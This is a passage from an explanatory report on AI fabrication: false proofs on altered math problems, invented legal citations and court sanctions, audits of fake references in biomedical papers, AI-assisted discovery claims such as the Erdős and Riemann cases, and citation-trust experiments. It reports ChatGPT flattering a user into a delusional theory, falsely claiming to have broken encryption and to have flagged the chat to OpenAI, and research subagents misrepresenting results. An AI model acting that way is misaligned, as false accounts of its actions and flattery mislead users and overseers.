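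Other remedies did less. When two Qwen models each chose the best of their own four answers, the rate fell by 5.4 and 8.6 points. The four answers often included one that pointed out the flaw, so better choices would have lowered the rate much further, but the model chose a false proof instead. The models' stated confidence was little help in picking out the honest answers. Training the smaller model further on examples of good behaviour lowered its rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

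These results come from 2025 models and problems no harder than undergraduate mathematics. BrokenArXiv, a later family of benchmarks, uses research mathematics. Models must judge statements from real papers that have been altered, for example by reversing an inequality or weakening a condition. *Euston* (2026), a paper on training models to resist this failure, points out that a model can get a perfect score on a test with only altered statements by always answering "false". *BrokenMath* partly guards against this by also scoring models on the true versions, on which a model that rejects everything would score zero. The AuthorityBench results on true claims show why this safeguard is needed.

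### Invented data and opposite findings

Models can also invent whole datasets. In 2023, a group of eye surgeons asked GPT-4, with its data analysis tool, to produce the results of a clinical trial that had never taken place. They specified that one type of corneal transplant should do better than another, and in the dataset it did. The test showed that a model of that time could make up trial data on request, but it is not evidence that a model would do so for a user who wanted real data. Unlike the doctors in the Mount Sinai cases, the surgeons knew that the results were false.

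A more useful test would check whether a model can explain a finding and its opposite equally well. Some altered problems in *BrokenMath* come close, because they ask for a proof of the opposite of a true result, such as a winning strategy for a player who is bound to lose. But the study counted how often models attempted such proofs, and didn't test whether they were as convincing as proofs of the true versions.

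There appears to be no sound test of whether a model can explain a scientific finding and its opposite equally well. Researchers could tell a model in one conversation that afternoon naps damage hearing and in another that they protect it, and ask for the mechanism each time. Experts would rate both explanations without knowing which finding, if either, was real. If the ratings were equal over many such pairs, a good explanation from the model would be no reason to believe one finding over its opposite. The findings would have to be new to the experts, who might otherwise rate an explanation by whether they agreed with its conclusion.

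## Fabricated citations found in court filings and published papers

A fabricated reference does little harm if the person using the model looks it up and deletes it. Court decisions and audits of published papers record some of the references that nobody deleted. Judges can order lawyers to explain where a citation came from, so court records often describe how the mistake happened. The audits cover millions of papers, but the auditors usually have only the references as evidence.

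### Lawyers who did not look up their cases

The first famous case was Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of court decisions about AI errors. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Asking for the full text of a source is a useful check only if the text comes from somewhere other than the model that supplied the reference.

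Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark dispute in the same court, ended much worse for the client. The National Law Review (2026) describes how the defendant's lawyer found cases through an internet search, put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. When Judge Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and he then filed a brief citing another nonexistent case. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had exposed the citations.

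A model that cannot search case records can judge a citation only by how plausible it looks. Invented citations usually look plausible, so three such reviews can easily miss the same fakes. The lawyer could have looked up 60 case names in a few hours at most, and he admitted that he had access to legal research tools through a bar library.

Penalties depend heavily on what lawyers do after a court finds the fake cases. In its *Order Imposing Non-Monetary Sanctions* (2025), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina required a lawyer who had apologised promptly to take three extra hours of legal training. A fine was probably not an option, because his clients had dropped the case before the court began sanctions proceedings. In Illinois, a Cook County court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and his firm $49,500 over 14 misrepresentations of the law in one brief, according to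 UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026). The company LawDistrict counted more than $1.15 million in recorded fines and fee awards for AI errors, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

### What the court database includes and misses

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025. His database listed 1,455 of them on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November.

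Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He leaves out cases where one side merely accused the other, except for a few he adds at his discretion. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

Charlotin's database includes a fake citation only if somebody noticed it, a judge wrote about it and Charlotin learned of the decision. Lawyers sometimes miss fake citations in their opponents' filings, and the ABA Journal reports that courts have begun to criticise them for it. In Noland v. Land of the Free (2025), a California appeals court fined the lawyer who had filed the fakes $10,000, but also refused to award legal fees to the winning side, whose lawyers had missed them. The database's coverage is strongest for the United States because US court records are easier to obtain.

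Judges must also decide what counts as fabricated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* quotes a New York ruling on this question, Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty. The judge counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the citation led somewhere else and had nothing to do with the point. He did not count wrong page numbers, wrong case names, or real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely misdescribed. This is close to the distinction between fabricated, corrupted and unsupporting citations. The lawyer never explained where her citations came from. The judge inferred that she had used AI, because the only other plausible explanation was that a person had made them up deliberately.

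LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors in court filings and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were quotations that did not appear in the cited opinion. The share of misdescriptions is probably too low, because a clerk can spot a nonexistent case much faster than a misdescribed one.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people in the database were representing themselves. A British collection shows the same pattern. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) assigned 64 of 100 entries to people or companies without a lawyer (or lawyers representing themselves) and 18 to lawyers and their teams, with the rest mixed or unclear. He cautions that the figures don't show which group makes more mistakes. That would require knowing the total number of filings each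 group prepared with AI. The person who signs a filing may not have produced the fake citation. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that three briefs in an Oregon winery dispute contained 15 fake cases and eight invented quotations, and that one of the clients may have helped generate them.

The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. That may be right, but the recent figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. The four quarters total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Yet the database held only about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, the total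 for earlier years has grown by about a third since then. The third-quarter figure would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's current figure.

Charlotin considers the total of 2,334 cases fairly small. Nobody can say what share of all AI-assisted filings they represent, because there is no count of the filings without errors.

### Fake cases as a sign of a weak argument

In March 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in two lawyers' briefs in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*. The court fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double costs. Its opinion, written by Judge Bush (2026), also considered whether a fake citation is evidence about the argument it supports. The lawyers would not say whether they had used AI, and LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep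 Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that they had.

American courts can punish lawyers for a frivolous appeal. An appeal is "frivolous as filed" if no argument could have won it, and "frivolous as argued" if the lawyers misrepresented the law or the facts, even if a better argument was available. The Sixth Circuit ruled that citing fake cases makes an appeal frivolous as argued. In a footnote, Bush suggests that fake citations could also be evidence that an appeal is frivolous as filed, because AI is more likely to invent cases when few or no real ones support the point. He declined to conclude that this appeal was frivolous as filed, because some real case law might have supported it.

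The claim that AI hallucinations are more likely when little real authority exists has a weak source. Bush took it from the Noland decision, which took it from the South Carolina bankruptcy court. That court wrote only that hallucinations "may be more likely" in that situation, and it cited a Forbes article. The wording had changed from "may be" to "are" by the time the claim appeared in the Sixth Circuit. Experiments support the claim better, since models tend to fabricate more references on topics with little literature.

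A lawyer in a South Carolina bankruptcy case asked Microsoft's Copilot for cases to support his argument that a company's assets were protected because its owners had filed for bankruptcy, a position he admitted was "weak". Copilot supplied two cases that did not exist, with short summaries that made them look genuine. He then filed a corrected motion with real cases, but the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina found that these did not appear to support his position.

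The fake citations in the Sixth Circuit case fit less well. The lawyers cited a 2022 decision called Jones v. Hamilton County for the standard appeals courts use to review sanctions. The volume and page number led to unrelated decisions from another court, but the standard was correct, and the Sixth Circuit had confirmed it in a real 2023 case with the same name. The same brief also cited Jones for the claim that people who represent themselves are exempt from this kind of sanction. The real decision had upheld such a sanction, so here the false citation did accompany a bad argument.

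A lawyer who cited fake cases and still won on the merits would be a clearer counterexample. None of these cases provides one, but they are a poor test. The client in Flycatcher lost because of the fake citations, and the South Carolina dispute had apparently settled before the court ruled on it. The Sixth Circuit rejected the appeal on its merits, but had also found that the appeal might have had some real support. Sanctions rulings can't answer the question, because courts punish fake citations even when a real case would have supported the same point.

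When Naboulsi asked models for at least two citations, 60.8% of answers about nonexistent works contained a fabricated reference, compared with 44.9% of answers about well-known works. As a rough estimate, finding a fabricated reference would multiply the odds that no real source exists by about 1.35. A judge who had thought this 50% likely should now think it about 58% likely. These figures come from several fields and from models without web search, so they may not apply closely to legal tools. But if a model often invents citations because somebody asked for them, one fake case is weak evidence that no real case supports the argument.

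If a lawyer fails to replace a fake case with a real one after a court has asked, as happened in South Carolina, that is much stronger evidence against the argument than the fake citation itself. The same applies to a scientific claim, provided that someone who knows the literature searches for a real source.

### Two audits of published papers

Maxim Topaz, who also led the comparison of 26 models, and his colleagues at Columbia University audited 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles, and contained 126 million references, of which the researchers could verify 97.1 million. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the results, which appeared in The Lancet.

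Software retrieved the official record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the paper. If the two did not match, the reference went through several filters to remove false alarms and then a search of four databases. A reference that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else, the researchers recorded an ordinary reference error.

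Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate for 2025 was one in 458, and for January and most of February 2026 it was one in 277. Most affected papers had one or two, but in a 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the researchers could check were fabricated. All 18 were about the article's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

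In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used statistical methods to study 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Software looked up each title in two large indexes and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed items that were not academic works and corrected titles the software had extracted badly, leaving 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search resolved some of these.

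Many of the unmatched references were not fabricated. Before 2023 the share of unmatched references was fairly stable, and a manual inspection suggested that most of them resulted from formatting problems or works missing from the indexes. Zhao and colleagues treated this share as the normal error rate and attributed any later excess to hallucination. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly hosts work in social science and law. If those trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025.

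| | The Lancet audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million in PubMed Central | 2.5 million from PubMed Central and three preprint servers |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025 |
| How ordinary errors are removed | Filters and database searches for each suspicious reference | Subtraction of the unmatched share from before 2023 |
| Result | 4,046 references identified as fabricated | An estimated 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025 |
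| Can it identify a particular fake? | Yes, with 91% precision | No, it estimates only the total |

### Why the totals differ so much

The wider range of papers explains only a small part of the gap. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 nonexistent references in August 2025, about twice as many in one month as the Lancet audit found in just over three years.

The Lancet audit probably misses many fabricated references because it uses identifiers to find the official records it checks references against. The software had no record to compare with a reference that lacked an identifier, and such references were presumably among the 29 million that the researchers could not verify. The neurocritical care study found that models often leave identifiers out.

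Strict filters also lower the count because they probably exclude some fabricated references, though they protect authors from false accusations. At 91% precision, about 9% of the 4,046 references that the system called fabricated, or roughly 360, were not fabricated. Precision does not measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high if ordinary references also became harder to match after 2022, for example because authors began to cite more software, web pages or very recent preprints that the indexes did not yet cover. Subtracting the earlier rate removes only errors that stayed constant. Before the Google Scholar search, the unmatched share was several times the final excess in PubMed Central, so even a modest change in ordinary errors could matter. Zhao and colleagues report that their results held up when they varied the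 method.

Their method also misses some false references. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as genuine. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar lists several papers citing it, even if the work itself can't be found, so a fabricated reference that other authors have copied could pass.

The Lancet figure is best read as a minimum because the researchers searched for each suspicious reference individually. The larger estimate probably gives a better idea of the scale, but it is less certain. Both audits show a steep rise, and that finding is more certain than either total.

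### How much of the rise comes from AI

An audit can't determine who or what wrote a particular reference. The Lancet paper lists three possible sources: uncritical use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. It reports signs of paper mills, including 11 articles in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. These sources overlap, since a paper mill can also use a chatbot.

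The timing is some evidence that AI contributed to the rise in fabricated references. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. The Lancet authors expected papers written with AI to appear in the archive from mid-2024, and fabricated references rose steeply that year. If the 2023 rate, one paper in 2,828, represents fabrication without AI, about 90% of the affected papers in early 2026 are in excess of what that rate would produce. This is only a rough guide to AI's share, because some authors were already using ChatGPT in 2023 and paper mills may have become busier for other reasons. Changes in which journals the archive indexes could also have affected the rate.

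Zhao and colleagues have a better baseline, since their data begin in 2020, well before ChatGPT. They also estimated from the wording of arXiv abstracts how much authors had used AI to write them. Nonexistent references were more common in fields and individual papers with more AI-like writing. Across fields the correlation was 0.441, so differences in estimated AI use account for only about a fifth of the variation, though the wording of an abstract is an imprecise guide to how authors found their references.

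Less experienced authors were more likely to cite nonexistent works. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained such citations had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than their counterparts on comparable papers, and about a third had published nothing before then. Inexperience could lead people both to rely more on AI and to check references less carefully, so it may explain part of the link between AI use and fake references. But inexperience would not explain the rise over time unless many more inexperienced authors had also begun to publish.

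Fabrication is also spread thinly across many papers. The share of papers in which at least half the references could not be matched barely changed, except on SSRN, where it rose by 2 percentage points. Papers with a small proportion of unmatched references increased much more. This pattern would be expected if authors took a few suggestions from a chatbot without checking them, rather than generating entire bibliographies.

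The combined evidence makes AI the most likely cause of most of the increase. The evidence is much weaker for any single paper, because people made reference errors, and sometimes invented sources, before chatbots existed.

### References that got past reviewers

Peer review does not reliably catch fabricated references, even at leading AI conferences. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, reported 100 hallucinated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe audited computational linguistics conferences and identified about 300 papers with hallucinated references.

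Zhao and colleagues caution that such audits concentrate on fields where AI use is especially common, so the rates they find may not apply elsewhere. Software also tends to flag genuine but obscure sources, so people often have to check its results by hand. A company that sells detection tools has an interest in finding many cases, though anyone can check a published list of references.

The US government's *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health (2025) also contained fake citations, which Trump administration officials played down, according to a news article in Science. Government reports would be much harder to audit than scientific papers, because few are reviewed the way journal articles are and no index covers all the documents they cite.

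arXiv moderators screen submissions before they appear but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were nonexistent, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators were evidently rejecting many poor papers for other reasons, which kept out some fake references, but an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references still got through.

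The researchers checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there. This comparison excludes preprints that journals rejected, some perhaps because of their references, so it may understate how much peer review catches. Rates of nonexistent references were lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth, but there was no clear trend between them.

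Fabricated references that reach print can make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that they could not match to any real publication. Someone who looks up a fabricated reference may find an entry with the same title and authors and conclude that the work exists. It is safer to look for the work itself, or at least for a record from its publisher.

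A familiar author's name does not show that a reference is real. Many authors listed in nonexistent references matched no real researcher, but those that matched one had on average 68.8% more publications than authors listed in comparable genuine references. When an invented paper names a real researcher, it is therefore more likely to name an established expert, whom a reader may recognise and trust.

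### Clean papers and sound conclusions

The audits measure how many published papers contain fake references, but not what share of AI-assisted papers do. If all the affected papers in early 2026, one in 277, came from authors who had used AI to find references, the rate among those authors' papers would depend on how many authors had done so. It would be about one in 139 if half of all authors had, and about one in 14 if only 5% had. The same audit is compatible with either rate, because nobody knows how many authors used AI this way and checked the results.

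A fabricated reference also doesn't make a paper's conclusion false. It may support a passing remark in the introduction, while the conclusion rests on a real experiment. The Lancet authors recommend corrections or retractions when fake references compromise a paper's conclusions, CIDRAP reports. Neither audit examined how often that happens.

The risk is greater for review articles, whose conclusions depend on the papers they cite. In the Lancet audit, reviews had a fabrication rate 57% higher than that of other papers. Doctors often use reviews to learn about subjects outside their specialty, and Topaz warns that people who write clinical guidelines may rely on evidence that does not exist.

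Neither audit checked whether real papers supported the claims they were cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider real citations that don't support the claim more common than nonexistent references and harder to detect. They are easier to catch in court, because the opposing lawyer has the expertise and a strong reason to read the cited cases. Few readers of a scientific paper have as much reason to read its references, unless they already doubt the claim.

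## Case reports: AI-assisted discoveries and what checking found

When someone announces a discovery by an AI system, others often have a strong reason to check it. A few of these claims are documented in enough detail to trace from announcement to check. They include a theory with no support, a list of "new" solutions that had already been published, and a claimed proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics.

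### A theory that existed only in a conversation

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the conversation turned to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT soon told Brooks that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he hadn't graduated from high school, ChatGPT countered the objection. Hill and Freedman (2025) report in the New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* that, over almost three weeks and nearly 300 hours, Brooks came to believe he had found a theory that could break encryption and make levitation possible. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the theory was real, and it kept assuring him that it was.

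According to Futurism, ChatGPT also falsely claimed to have used the theory, "chronoarithmics", to break high-level encryption, and persuaded Brooks that the world's digital infrastructure was in danger. Brooks sent warnings to everybody he could find, in which he accidentally wrote "chromoarithmics". ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment. This is consistent with a chatbot continuing Brooks's text rather than drawing on a worked-out theory, though a typo is also easy to overlook.

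Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the roughly million-word transcript. *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户* (Nolan, 2025), an article in the Chinese edition of Fortune, reports that he found ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT was reporting an action it had not taken, much as Claude did when it claimed to have calculated a cosine.

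Brooks escaped the delusion with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in the earlier conversation. None of the theory held up. Until then, all his evidence had come from the system that made the claim, so asking it again could not add any. The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca made the same mistake when they got copies of court opinions from the chatbot that had invented the cases. A better test, which required no mathematics, would have been to encrypt a short message and ask Brooks to read it.

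Online Journalism Awards' *The dangerous consequences of chatbot delusions* describes a similar case, that of Jacob Irwin, a young man with autism whom ChatGPT led to believe he had made a major scientific breakthrough. He was later hospitalized with psychosis.

### Real papers and a false claim of novelty

In October 2025 several OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had made progress on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of these problems and marks each as open or solved. Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven others.

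Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions to the problems that he hadn't known about. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on his site means only that he personally knows of no solution. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

The papers would have passed both an existence check and a support check, since they did contain the solutions. The announcement was false because those solutions had already been published. The only evidence of novelty was the label on Bloom's list, which was known to be out of date in places. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these changes only recorded the rediscovery or verification of an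 older solution.

People describing the model's work made the false claim; the model did not confabulate it. The search itself was useful. The Decoder says such searches help most when papers are scattered or use inconsistent terminology, and the mathematician Terence Tao saw them as AI's most immediate value to mathematics.

OpenAI handled its next such claim differently. In May 2026 it announced that a model had disproved a belief mathematicians had held about an Erdős problem for nearly 80 years. According to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), the company published the result with supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, who was well placed to know whether the result was new.

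### Two research papers that their reviewers rejected

A research agent is a language model that plans a project, writes and runs code, and reports the results with little human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to review the agents' work. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet online. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access.

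The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6.

For the lower-scoring paper, the agent had to design an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm was supposed to sound when new data differed from the old in a way that made the predictions worse, and to use something specific to this type of model. The agent tested several signals from inside the model, found none that worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help.

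Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this "a huge leap". He knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so its observations were probably right, but they didn't rule out signals it hadn't tried. The agent also recommended a simpler alarm, which Nguyen considered either identical to one published method or a fraction of another. The alarm's AUROC was 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

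The second agent studied whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality into traits and control each one by adjusting the model's parameters. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand, and that its results did not hold when it expanded the set to ten. The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so a model could score well by picking up the vocabulary alone. In its main finding, the agent conceded that its method was no better than an existing one when both had the same capacity.

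Neither reviewer accused the agents of making anything up. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments failed, and supplied a script to reproduce every result. This surprised some of the team, since six of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected to find fabricated or hallucinated results in the logs.

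While producing the papers, the main agents delegated work to subagents, and the researchers found five instances in which a subagent hallucinated or misrepresented results. The main agents had instructions to double-check the subagents' work and caught all five. The researchers don't report how many of the five involved experiments that had never run and how many were false accounts of real ones. Their count also excludes any instances that both they and the main agents missed. They don't report whether anybody checked that the references in the two papers were real.

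The five cases suggest that checking helped keep the final papers clean. Without the instruction to double-check, some of these results might have reached the drafts. Testing that would require running the same projects with and without the instruction.

Checking improved the conclusions much less. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper had warned that the failure of "six hand-designed statistics" did not establish that nothing would work. This was essentially Nguyen's objection. The agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than running better experiments. Their own reviewers never recommended acceptance, but there were only two papers, both bad, so it is unclear whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

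The study has other weaknesses. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But a repeat of the first project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, produced similar failures. That agent also reported a negative finding rather than inventing a positive one.

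### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

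A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and updating one outdated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, whereas Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

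A wrong sign is an ordinary error rather than invented evidence, but it misled readers in the same way. They saw what looked like a complete proof of something the argument didn't establish. The error also spread to two other manuscripts, so their agreement with the first gave it no further support, though it might have appeared to.

Mathematicians have judged the remaining manuscripts very differently. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about those without a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College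 London went through 30 in number theory. He considered only seven relevant and found only one with a formal check, so some fields may be far below the overall figure of 42%.

Poor writing makes errors harder to find. In her ACS article *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also reports that ChatGPT dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination", but doesn't say which one or whether ChatGPT was right.

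The best-known manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript claims a weaker result, that none has a real part above 7/8. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for it. Human experts have since worked through the proof, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts with other recent AI proofs. It may have been easier to follow than most because people had edited the text for readability. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the proof also builds on known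 techniques, including some by the university's Alexander Dunn.

### Proofs that others can check, and proofs they must take on trust

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. That day, Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) could cite only his part in earlier AI-assisted breakthroughs as lending weight to the claim.

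A day later, the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, a public library of mathematics that Lean has already checked, certified both the proof and the statement it proves. They had run several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The code depends directly only on Mathlib, so no step relies on a paper that a reader would have to look up. With the proof certified, Alpöge's record hardly mattered, and nobody had to trust his understanding. He wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

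This also makes the weaker 7/8 result true, since it follows from the full hypothesis, but it doesn't make OpenAI's argument for that result valid. A wrong proof can reach a true conclusion, just as a fabricated reference can be attached to a true claim.

On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so outsiders cannot check it for errors. OpenAI's earlier manuscripts included both spectacular successes and invalid proofs, a record that gives outsiders some reason to take the claim seriously.

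A valid Lean proof can accompany a paper that makes a different argument. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably true, but the Lean code is not evidence for the paper's argument, much like a citation that doesn't support the claim it is attached to.

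Most new claims outside mathematics can't be proved this way. The closest equivalent is data and code that others can run, such as the script the research agents supplied. Readers can use it to confirm, without trusting the agents, that a detector scored 0.60. But they can't use it to determine whether six failed signals justify a conclusion about all possible signals.

### What the failed attempts would add

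All these cases came to light because they were dramatic. Journalists had more reason to write about a man whom ChatGPT had convinced of a looming digital catastrophe than about somebody who doubted its flattery after ten minutes. The cases show that such things happen, and sometimes how, but not how often.

Companies also choose which results to publish. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in the summer of 2026 and said that each had cost less than $2,000, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. For the October release, OpenAI gave a total of about 4,000 problems. Sutherland wants it to also publish the list of problems the model failed to solve.

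The failures matter because even a small share of convincing wrong proofs adds up over thousands of attempts. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems, and for 2% of the other 3,700 it produces a false proof good enough to pass the company's screening. The company would publish 74 false proofs with the 300 real ones, so about one in five published proofs would be wrong. The 2% is an illustration, but models have written proofs of false theorems in tests. OpenAI's instructions may have encouraged false proofs. Thezvi quotes a line telling the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open", although International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company did not publish its prompts.

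Nobody knows that error rate, which a reader would need to judge a single unchecked manuscript. The three withdrawals set only a minimum for it, because most of the proofs without a Lean version have not yet been read carefully. The number of failed attempts does not matter for a result with a Lean proof of the right statement, because the checking program would reject a false proof.

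## Experiments on readers: how citations, length and detail affect belief

A reader who can't check a manuscript or a reference has to judge it by how it reads. Researchers have varied the citations, length or supporting detail of an answer and measured how much people believe it. All three can raise belief, usually without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Most participants were paid online workers with little at stake, and several of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024.

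### Citations that few people open

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people in March 2024 and had each ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own. Participants rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. About a third saw answers without citations, and the rest saw answers with either one or five. Some of those shown citations got links relevant to the answer, while others got random links from other participants' questions. The study's website found the relevant links by searching Google for the text of the finished answer, so even these weren't GPT-4's sources.

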